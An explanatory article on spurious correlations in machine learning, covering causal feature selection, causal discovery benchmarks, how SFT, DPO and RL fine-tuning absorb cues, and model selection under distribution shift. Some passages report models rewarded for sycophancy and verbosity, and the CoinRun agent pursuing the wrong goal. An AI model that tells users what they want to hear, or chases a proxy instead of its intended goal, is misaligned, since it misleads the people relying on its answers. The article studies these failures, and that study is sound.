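X has no effect on Y, but it contains information about the missing cause C₁. With all variances equal to 1, the expected squared error is 2 for a model that uses C₂ alone and 1.5 for one that also uses X. Now suppose that the variance of X rises by 4 in a new environment. The extra variation may come from a faulty instrument that measures X, or from greater variation in C₁ itself. For models trained before the change, the errors are:

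| Source of the extra variation | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement of X | 2 | 2.5 |
| The hidden cause C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |

The developer should drop X in one case and keep it in the other. But the recorded features have the same distribution in both, so no rule that uses only unlabelled data can choose correctly in both cases. Someone has to know which of the two changes is plausible, or obtain some labels.

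The gains on real data were modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals from four weather variables, treating each day as an environment. Their method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features that appear in every set with a stable relation to the outcome, found no such features, and its error was 47.4. A model that adjusted every coefficient for each day did best, with an error of 30.4. On census incomes, the improvement over ordinary regression was well within the variation between test folds. Zuo and Wang's method cannot learn to drop a proxy unless the proxy fails in at least one training environment.

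### What causal structure does for accuracy

Knowing the causal structure can also help a developer identify redundant features when the data distribution doesn't shift. The Markov boundary of a label consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, so it includes symptoms, which a causal filter would exclude. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set of features that contains all the information the table has about the label.

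*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of restricting models to the true Markov boundary on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples. The restriction lowered the median error by 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network and 12% for TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. It lowered the error by only 4% for boosted trees and 2% for the lasso, both of which already select features as they train.

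The saving comes from having less to estimate. In ordinary linear regression with p features, n samples and noise variance σ², estimation adds an expected

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

to the error, provided that the p features include the whole boundary. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.67σ² for 400 features and 0.04σ² for 40.

In practice a developer has to estimate the boundary, which removes most of the advantage. Wan and colleagues tried three estimation algorithms. One of them, GES, finished only 9% of the tasks with 80 features in the time allowed, and results for the other two stop at 200 features, although the true boundary helps most in larger tables. Estimated boundaries also tended to leave out relevant features, which does more harm than including irrelevant ones. The estimation error from an irrelevant feature shrinks as data accumulate, but the loss from a missing relevant feature remains.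 At 200 features, HITON-MB found just under half of the boundary, and in only 1% of tasks did TabPFN perform better with its selection than with all the features. Grow-Shrink found three quarters of the boundary, and its selection improved on the full set in 37% of tasks, although it included more irrelevant features.

All these tasks had the same distribution in training and testing, so the results don't measure robustness to a distribution shift. The results still suggest that a developer who is unsure about a feature should usually keep it, unless the developer has a specific reason to expect its link to the label to break.

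### Causal discovery and the order of variances

Causal discovery algorithms are used to infer from data which variables cause which. They count as inference mechanisms here, and some of them have a failure mode that a developer can work out by hand.

Correlation is symmetric, which makes causal direction hard to infer. If A and B are correlated, the graphs A → B and B → A may fit equally well. Many algorithms therefore search only for a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same pattern of independence. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, seemed to do better. It searches for the acyclic graph that predicts the variables with the smallest total squared error, and on simulated data it came very close to the true graph.

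Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found out why in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. Suppose B = A + noise, where A and the noise each have a variance of 1, so that B has a variance of 2. A graph's score is the variance of its cause plus the variance in its effect that the cause leaves unexplained, and the graph with the lower score is chosen. A → B scores 1 + 1 = 2 and B → A scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the correct graph is chosen. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100. The scores become 100 + 1 = 101 and 2 + 50 = 52, so the wrong graph is chosen. If both variables are rescaled to a variance of 1, the two graphs tie.

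The method therefore tends to draw arrows from variables with low variance to variables with high variance. In simulations this direction is usually correct, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of causal paths along which variance increases from start to end. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives the causal order, and 0.5 is chance level. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in simulations with commonly used settings.

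To see how much this explained, they wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, on the raw data. They then standardized the data, giving every variable the same variance. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise performed far worse. Another version of GOLEM improved, but still recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. Algorithms that rely on independence tests, such as PC, avoid this particular error because their results do not depend on the variables' units.

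Real data may offer no such clue. In a well-known data set on protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57, and no algorithm was consistently ahead.

Standardizing the data does not make a simulation a fair test. In a chain of four variables where each equals the one before plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours increase along the causal order, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, and rescaling does not change them. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) uses a related pattern in an algorithm that sorts variables by how much of their variance the others can explain. The algorithm works equally well on raw and standardized simulations.

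Later benchmarks have mostly been discouraging. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) tested neural methods on simulated data that met all their theoretical assumptions. The methods still struggled to recover the graph, and more data or larger networks barely helped. *CausalArena* (2026) compared algorithms with a baseline that puts the variables in random order, using ten types of graph. LiNGAM, an established method for data with non-Gaussian noise, scored below this baseline on all ten, and NOTEARS scored no higher than it on seven. GIES, which can use data from experiments, beat the baseline on every type.

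*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) cites a test with wind tunnel sensors in which a version of PC for time series performed about as well as random guessing. Across their 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt ran PC on 14 tables, and it found causes in only 4. For unemployment, one of the "causes" was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result.

A developer can check for some of these problems before running an algorithm. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for financial records, including whether extreme values are too common and whether interventions are too rare to reveal their effects. In the paper's data, 40 of 71 kinds of action occurred too rarely for an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation to be detectable. Simple pairwise correlation recovered more of the known structure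 than tuned discovery methods under one way of ranking the pairs, and at least as much under another.

### When to exclude a feature

Excluding a feature is justified when a developer has a specific reason to expect its link to the label to weaken sharply or reverse, and the remaining features can still predict the label well. The retention contracts in IBM's resignation data met the first condition because the developers knew why the pattern would end. Neither classifying a feature as non-causal nor the output of a causal discovery algorithm is enough by itself to justify excluding it.

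A causal feature can still have a misleading association with the outcome. Asthma does affect a pneumonia patient's risk, so a causal filter could have kept both asthma and its misleading pattern in the pneumonia models.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used can settle doubtful cases. Assuming linear models and plenty of training data, Kostin and colleagues prove that, beyond a minimum that depends on the number of features, the number of examples needed to choose between two candidate models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' expected errors in that setting. They also show that no method can do substantially better. When Δ is small, the choice needs more labels, but a wrong choice also does less harm. In their disease example, choosing between all four features and the set without X₃ takes about 40 times as many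 labels when t is 1.3 as when it is 3.

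## Choosing how to fine-tune a language model

Developers can't remove a feature such as length or politeness from text by deleting a column, as they could with a table. Most developers who build on a language model also start with one that someone else has pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Their main decision is how to fine-tune it, that is, how to train it further for a particular use. The argument for choosing a method in advance applies to fine-tuning only if pretrained models still use spurious associations and fine-tuning methods differ predictably in which ones they teach.

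### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models link sentence structure to subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a city's country or a film's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech, and the wording gave no other hint of the subject. When they asked for the same facts in a structure that belonged to a different subject, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94% to 40% in the 13-billion-parameter model, so greater size did not help.

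Within a subject, the largest model was just as accurate with key words replaced by antonyms as with synonyms, even though the antonyms reversed the meaning. But its accuracy fell to 13% on random words in the right grammatical order, so structure alone was rarely enough.

The evidence for models as released is more mixed. When Shaib and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B to judge the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms dropped from 85% to 48% when the prompts used a structure from another task. Llama 4 Maverick (2025) showed no drop on the same test and did better with paraphrases from another task. All of Llama's scores on the tweets are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests a very small test set.

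Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have similar problems. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o (2024) had answered wrongly. With the help of GPT-4o and human reviewers, they picked out errors that a misleading feature seemed to cause, such as mistaking a sunny scene for a rainy one because of an umbrella. They then generated images with and without each feature. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

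None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier and including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3, scored above 37.9% on the original 124 images, where guessing would get 40.7%. o3 scored 29.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Part of this gap comes from selection, since every question about the 124 images was one that a strong model had already got wrong. On the generated images with the misleading feature, o3 scored 50.0%.

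After fine-tuning on generated images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on original images whose misleading features it had not seen in training, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Yang, Lee and colleagues infer that some of models' normal accuracy comes from shortcuts. The fine-tuned model may also have learned a new shortcut of avoiding the most obvious answer.

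Much newer models still make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from developers including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find simple, written in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. This is weak evidence of shortcuts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, so chance could account for most of the difference. The benchmark also doesn't isolate any spurious feature. SpuriVerse does, but its results include no models newer than early 2025.

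### Where a spurious cue enters

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token of those answers. The loss for a prompt x and an answer y is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which makes SFT a form of ERM with the next token as the label. The model imitates whatever the answers have in common. If all of them are long, or all agree with the user, it learns to write that way.

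Other methods use comparisons, in which people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model is a network trained to give the chosen answer the higher score. If people tend to choose longer answers, the model will score longer answers higher. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that reward models exploit.

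In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. The usual objective is

average reward − β · (divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When a reward model supplies the reward, RL pushes the language model towards any spurious feature that the reward model favours. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead. Such a check gives no credit for length or agreement, but the model may still come to act on an irrelevant cue in the prompt.

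A common version, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones count as +1.73 and the others as −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that prompt.

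Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. For each answer it computes

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The margin m is r for the chosen answer minus r for the rejected one, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the same logistic loss as for a linear classifier. A length cue enters through the choice of winners, as it does with a reward model.

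### How much weight a cue gets

As a simplified example, suppose the chosen answer is the more accurate of the two in 80% of comparisons and, independently, the longer one in 70%. If the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of features, DPO with unlimited data gives accuracy a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and length a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The model therefore still scores a short, accurate answer above a long, less accurate one. But if agreement with the user is another independent cue as strong as length, the two cues have a combined weight of 1.69, and the model scores a long, agreeable, wrong answer above a short, accurate one that contradicts the user.

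*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of model in general, using an approximation that holds for small margins. The model gives weight to a spurious feature if the feature is more common in chosen answers or is correlated with features that matter, unless these effects happen to cancel. More data from the same source does not remove the weight.

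If people judged answers only by accuracy, and the model measured accuracy perfectly, length would add no information about which answer they preferred. Its ideal weight would be zero, no matter how often accurate answers were also long. The failure occurs only when a cue still helps predict people's choices after the model accounts for quality, for instance because people reward visible effort or because the model measures quality badly.

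Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Only price, distance and rating made a hotel better, but features such as lobby size and the number of employees were correlated with better hotels in the training data. The model's accuracy was 92% on data similar to the training data, 74% when those features no longer predicted quality, and 64% when they were correlated with worse hotels.

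Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, with the winner picked at random. A model that prefers the longer answer in such a pair is wrong half the time, and its loss is lowest when it is indifferent. Suppose ties make up a quarter of the data and the cue's variance is five times as large in them as in ordinary pairs. In the simplest case of the theory, the weight on the cue is then at most

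0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 37.5%

of what it would have been. In the hotel task, ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlations reversed, with no loss on data like the training data.

Some ties are more useful than others, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model without ties, then select the ties on which it has the largest margins in either direction. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The table gives percentage accuracy with reversed correlations and 500 ties. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always the better one, and in training it usually contained more emojis.

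| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

All the training used DPO, so these gains come from the data. They also depend on knowing the spurious cue, because the researchers made each tie by replacing known spurious features in an answer. A discussion under the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes another limit. If people can judge only how good an answer looks on careful inspection, they will build ties between answers that look equally good. Training on those ties can reduce the weight the model gives to superficial polish, but it cannot teach the model to distinguish good answers from those that only look good on inspection.

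### Correcting a model without knowing the cue

For classifiers, a developer can use the model's own errors as a guide. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, train a network by ERM and then run it on data they held back. Each held-back example gets a weight proportional to

exp(γ(1 − p)),

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The method finds the k directions in the network's internal features along which the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the scores that can use only those directions. With two classes and k = 10, this means learning 20 numbers, whereas the last layer of a ResNet-50 has more than 4,000.

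Gourabathina and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets, including two text tasks with BERT, a language model from 2018. Without any group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It beat ERM by 0.9 and 6.1 points on the two sets of hospital records. Some of the figures for competing methods come from other researchers' papers, so small differences are hard to interpret.

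They also prove that group DRO can leave a developer worse off when the list of groups is incomplete. For at least one group the developer might omit, either ERM is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for those groups has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

The correction depends on held-back examples in which the spurious feature does not match the label. Without them, the network makes no errors that would reveal the feature. Because the method adjusts class scores, its results provide little evidence about models that write text.

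### Supervised fine-tuning and preference methods on the same data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted the same cues in the training data for SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from answers individually marked good or bad. In one data set, for example, good answers contained an irrelevant date and bad ones did not. The cue was present in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The researchers trained 162 models in all, using nine data sets and three sizes of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models from 2024.

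No method was best on every task. On most questions about a document, SFT scored about 40% to 48% and the preference methods 30% to 34%. The preference methods did better on arithmetic problems, even when the cue was in 90% of the data. Some models improved as the cue became more common.

A method can be more accurate on a task without being more robust to the cue. Shuieh and colleagues note that SFT was more accurate on document questions, but its accuracy there also dropped more sharply as the cue became more common. The study had 162 models, one for each combination of settings, so it cannot separate a small difference between methods from variation between runs. A developer could take the results as a reason to test both kinds of method on the task in hand, but hardly as a reason to rule one out beforehand.

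### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

In early 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues summed up their comparison of the two approaches as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". If this were true in general, it could be used to choose between them in advance. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It studies models that find a path through a network of points, and proves that SFT memorizes how often each next step occurred with a given current point and destination. A model that has seen paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, therefore has no basis for combining them.

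In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the failure that Chu and colleagues had found and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt specified other commands, such as letters or arbitrary symbols, and the SFT model's success rate fell to zero.

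The model could still solve the puzzles. When Lin and colleagues gave it prompts with numbered commands but scored the old command words as correct, it succeeded in 93% of cases. The instructions had never varied in training, so the model could fit the data without using them. The researchers then gave every training example its own random command words. The table shows success rates in percent for a Qwen model. "Reasoning" means that the training answers included the steps that led to them.

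| Training | Usual commands | Letters | Arbitrary symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied commands | 91 | 92 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 73 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, reasoning and varied commands | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 76 | 55 | 10 |

Varying the commands fixed the failure with new instructions, but the model also needed examples of reasoning to handle harder puzzles. The comparison with RL is less decisive than it looks in the table. It includes no RL model trained on varied commands, and the other model in the study, a Llama, reached only 43% after RL even with the usual commands. The SFT models copied reasoning written by a model that had itself been trained with RL. Lin and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests, which a developer could do only with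 examples of the new conditions.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons gave RL more data than SFT. In their setup, the model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem during RL, while SFT normally used a single correct one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B (2024) on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem did worse. SFT came close to RL when trained on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, and matched it with about 138,000 answers, most of them wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful steps, and that larger sets include more of the rare solution methods.

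The source of the training answers also mattered. The best SFT model did better than RL, but nine tenths of its training answers came from a model that had already been through RL. The result is good evidence that the SFT objective does not itself prevent generalization, but it does little to show that a developer can do without RL.

Answer format may also explain some of the original gap. After SFT on answers from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores about 10%. A score that low probably means the model failed to give its answers in the expected form.

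*MEM1* (2025) compares RL and SFT on tasks that bundle several questions together. The RL model trained on bundles of two questions, and the SFT model on bundles of one, two and three. On bundles of eight, the RL model averaged 1.87 correct answers and the SFT model 0.03. Nobody has repeated this comparison with matched numbers of answers.

RL can also teach a model shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could call tools such as web search, and planted irrelevant cues in the prompts, each paired with a particular tool. When a cue later appeared in a task that did not need its tool, the agents called the tool anyway, up to 39% more often. This happened only if an agent had already learned to use the tool reliably, so testing an agent before that point could miss the problem.

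*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that in two Qwen models, SFT created many new internal features and abandoned many old ones, while RL changed few. Leaving most features alone should preserve general skills, but also any shortcuts the model acquired in pretraining.

### The CoinRun agent

When a model acts instead of classifying, a spurious association can determine what it aims for. In the standard example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used RL to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

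Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, just as bird and background fit the labels equally well in the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. The agent's inductive bias determined which of the two it learned to pursue. Running right is arguably the simpler rule, and the reward could not correct the agent for learning it. Unlike a classifier that gives a wrong label because it uses the wrong feature, this agent skillfully reached the wrong place, so researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization.

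Moya and colleagues think today's language models can fail in the same way when trained on preferences. A model that has learned to please people instead of informing them may behave well whenever the same answer does both. Ties are meant to separate these two goals, as levels with the coin in other places would have separated the possible goals in CoinRun.

### Documented failures and habits

Two choices have failure modes that a developer can anticipate from the data. Preference training on raw comparisons tends to reward a cue that helps predict the chosen answer. For a known cue such as length, the developer can count how often the chosen answer is longer before training. SFT with a single fixed instruction can produce a model that ignores new instructions, and the developer can read the prompts to see whether they vary. In both cases, the tested remedy is to change the data and keep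 the algorithm. The failure of RL agents with tools is also documented, but only in artificial tasks, and its trigger depends on how competent the agent becomes during training.

Some of the evidence that RL generalizes better than SFT comes from comparisons that gave the two methods unequal data. There are other good reasons to choose RL, such as having a reliable automatic check on the answers, while SFT takes less compute and is more stable. The evidence doesn't consistently favor either DPO or SFT as protection against spurious cues. The choice between Adam and Muon for fine-tuning is a matter of habit and speed, since none of these comparisons tested how it affects reliance on shortcuts.

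## Using known failure modes to select a model before deployment

A developer with several candidate models usually deploys the one with the highest held-out accuracy. This rule can select the model that relies most on a shortcut. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of the held-out images. A model that uses only the spurious feature scores 98%, so it is selected over a model that uses only the core feature and scores 95%. If the association disappears after deployment, the selected model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the other model's would have stayed at 95%.

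Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured how misleading a held-out score can be. They built data sets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images, in which a spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time. They trained a ResNet-18 on each data set by ERM and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. The table gives each selected model's accuracy in percent.

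| Task | Spurious feature | Validation | Test, average over groups | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon) | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |

The tissue model had the best validation score but performed close to chance on balanced test data. Gender, which has no single simple visual sign, harmed performance least, as expected from simplicity bias.

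These results do not show that a better model was available. One was available in the DomainBed comparison, where some IRM settings reduced the dependence on colour in Colored MNIST, but ordinary validation did not select them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a training method for new environments incomplete unless it includes a rule for selecting the model.

### When the two accuracies rise together

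Held-out accuracy remains the default because it is often a good guide. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues showed that, across many models and data sets, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state it as

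|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD)| ≤ ε for every model,

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a is positive and ε is small, ranking models by held-out accuracy also ranks them for the new conditions. If a is negative, the best model on held-out data is the worst one in use.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy can have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks to recognize objects in satellite images, in which the type of object was spuriously associated with the region of the world. The relation between the two accuracies was negative when they also corrupted the labels and trained the networks until they fit every training image. It was positive with clean labels, and positive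 but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller network prevented a perfect fit to the corrupted labels. On Colored MNIST, the relation was similarly positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high levels.

Core features cannot account for a wrong label, so a model has to put weight on irrelevant features to memorize one. A distribution shift can then move many of those features at once. Suppose the core feature gives an example a margin of 1, and the model has a weight of 0.1 on each of k irrelevant features. In new conditions, each irrelevant feature shifts by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. This lowers the margin by 0.05k on average, while the random variation in the margin grows only with the square root of k. The model misclassifies the example about 6% of the time with 10 irrelevant features and about 98% of the time with 50. More data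 can make this worse, because a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with one informative feature among 300, larger noisy training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

A developer can check for these conditions before deployment. If the labels are known to be noisy and the model still fits nearly all of them, its held-out score is less trustworthy. Clean labels are only partly reassuring. In these experiments, a spurious association without label noise did not reverse the relation, but in 2023 Damien Teney and colleagues found other relations on some real data sets when they used a more varied set of models.

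### Reversals hidden by an average

The relation can also be positive on average but negative for a large part of the data. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such parts. They train hundreds or thousands of different models and record which new examples each one classifies correctly. An optimizer then searches for a subset of these examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. They use some of the models to find the subset and others to measure the correlation. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

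| Data set | New examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

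The X-ray models were trained on four collections and then classified images in a fifth as normal or abnormal. The correlation was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection but −0.60 on the selected 55,000 images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lung lining) or an enlarged central chest area.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article by Jarvis, quotes a team member as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That percentage is the size of the group on which the model does worse overall, not the share of patients for whom it does worse. Suppose model A is right about 85 of 100 patients and model B about 75. If A gets 15 more patients right than B in a group of 23 and five fewer among the other 77, then A is the worse model for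 77% of the data, even if the two models disagree about only five of those 77 patients. A's worse performance in the larger group still matters if those five patients have something in common, as the pleural conditions suggest.

Two checks make it less likely that OODSelect found reversals by chance simply because it searches for them. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the reversal on X-rays was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and for the test had different architectures. Wrong labels in the new data are harder to rule out, since a better model will more often disagree with them. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the most frequently misclassified examples show a correlation near zero, which is evidence against general difficulty as the cause, but label errors could still contribute. The preprint's abstract calls the positive correlation "often"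 an artifact of averaging, while the published abstract says only that it can be one.

A hospital could not run this method before buying a model, because it needs labelled data from the new setting and at least several hundred trained models (610 for Camelyon and 1,010 for VLCS, by the team's criterion). Developers can use the published subsets to compare algorithms on these benchmarks. They can also apply the method's basic idea by comparing candidates on clinically meaningful subgroups as well as on the average.

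### Substitutes for the held-out score

Balancing the validation score over groups is the most direct substitute, but it fails when the rare groups are too small. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images in each minority group, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A model that is right on only 20% of a minority group has a 4% chance of classifying both images correctly. Among 50 such models with independent errors, there is an 87% chance that at least one does.

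The results were correspondingly unstable. One correction method, RR-ClArC, penalizes a network for reacting to the spurious feature, which requires group labels. Its worst-group accuracy on the squares was 53.6% with the true labels, but 75.2% with automatically generated labels that were wrong for about three images in 1,000. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mostly to selecting models using two examples per group, although they suspect that RR-ClArC is also less stable than other methods.

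Another substitute predicts accuracy from unlabelled data in the new setting, using, for example, the model's confidence or how often different models agree. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such predictors in *ODP-Bench*, on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they computed the rank correlation between each predictor's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one.

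| Data set | Type of shift | Average over ten predictors | Best predictor | Worst predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.75 | 0.99 | −0.83 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious background | 0.06 | 0.83 | −0.96 |
| CelebA | Spurious gender | 0.04 | 0.60 | −0.92 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Spurious race and sex | −0.25 | 0.78 | −0.85 |

On the last three data sets, the task was to predict accuracy on the worst group. The best predictor in each row helps a developer only if they can tell beforehand which one it will be. The difference between a model's confidence on validation data and on new data was the best predictor on Waterbirds, with a correlation of 0.83, but its correlation on CheXpert was −0.75, so ranking models by it would have put poor ones near the top.

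Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies blond men as not blond, so its confidence does not indicate the error. As a check, they ran five predictors on single categories of PACS, which are also subpopulations but have no strong spurious association. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their view that spurious associations are responsible, although PACS differs from the other data sets in other ways, and each of the three worst-group results is based on only 30 models.

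### A pneumonia model at two hospitals

Without a reliable score, a developer has to choose an algorithm based on the suspected shortcut. For example, in 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed differently across hospitals. Delzer and Bender add that hospital-specific markers, such as the metal token, correlated with how common pneumonia was.

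Chest X-ray models can still perform worse at new hospitals. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared ten model configurations on 466,135 X-rays from six countries. At a threshold that detected 95% of abnormal cases, the share of healthy patients that three leading models correctly cleared was 9 to 15 percentage points lower at hospitals absent from their training data than on public benchmarks. The drop could come from differences in patients or equipment as well as from shortcuts. No model was best on every data set or every finding.

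The procedure below combines steps from several studies. It is not an established standard, and none of the studies tested the whole sequence.

The first step is to list the suspected shortcuts. For X-rays, the list would include the hospital's marker, the type of scanner, medical devices visible in the image, and the patient's age, sex and race. Age is on the list because, as Jarvis notes, a model trained on pneumonia cases mostly from older patients may miss the disease in younger ones. Software can add to the list by grouping images according to which regions influenced the model's answer. Delzer and Bender used one such tool, Spectral Relevance Analysis, and noticed a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue from one hospital. But the tool consistently produced accurate group labels only for the artificial squares, and it never separated the images by gender. Any list will probably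 miss some shortcuts, because networks can recognize a patient's race from X-ray features that people cannot see.

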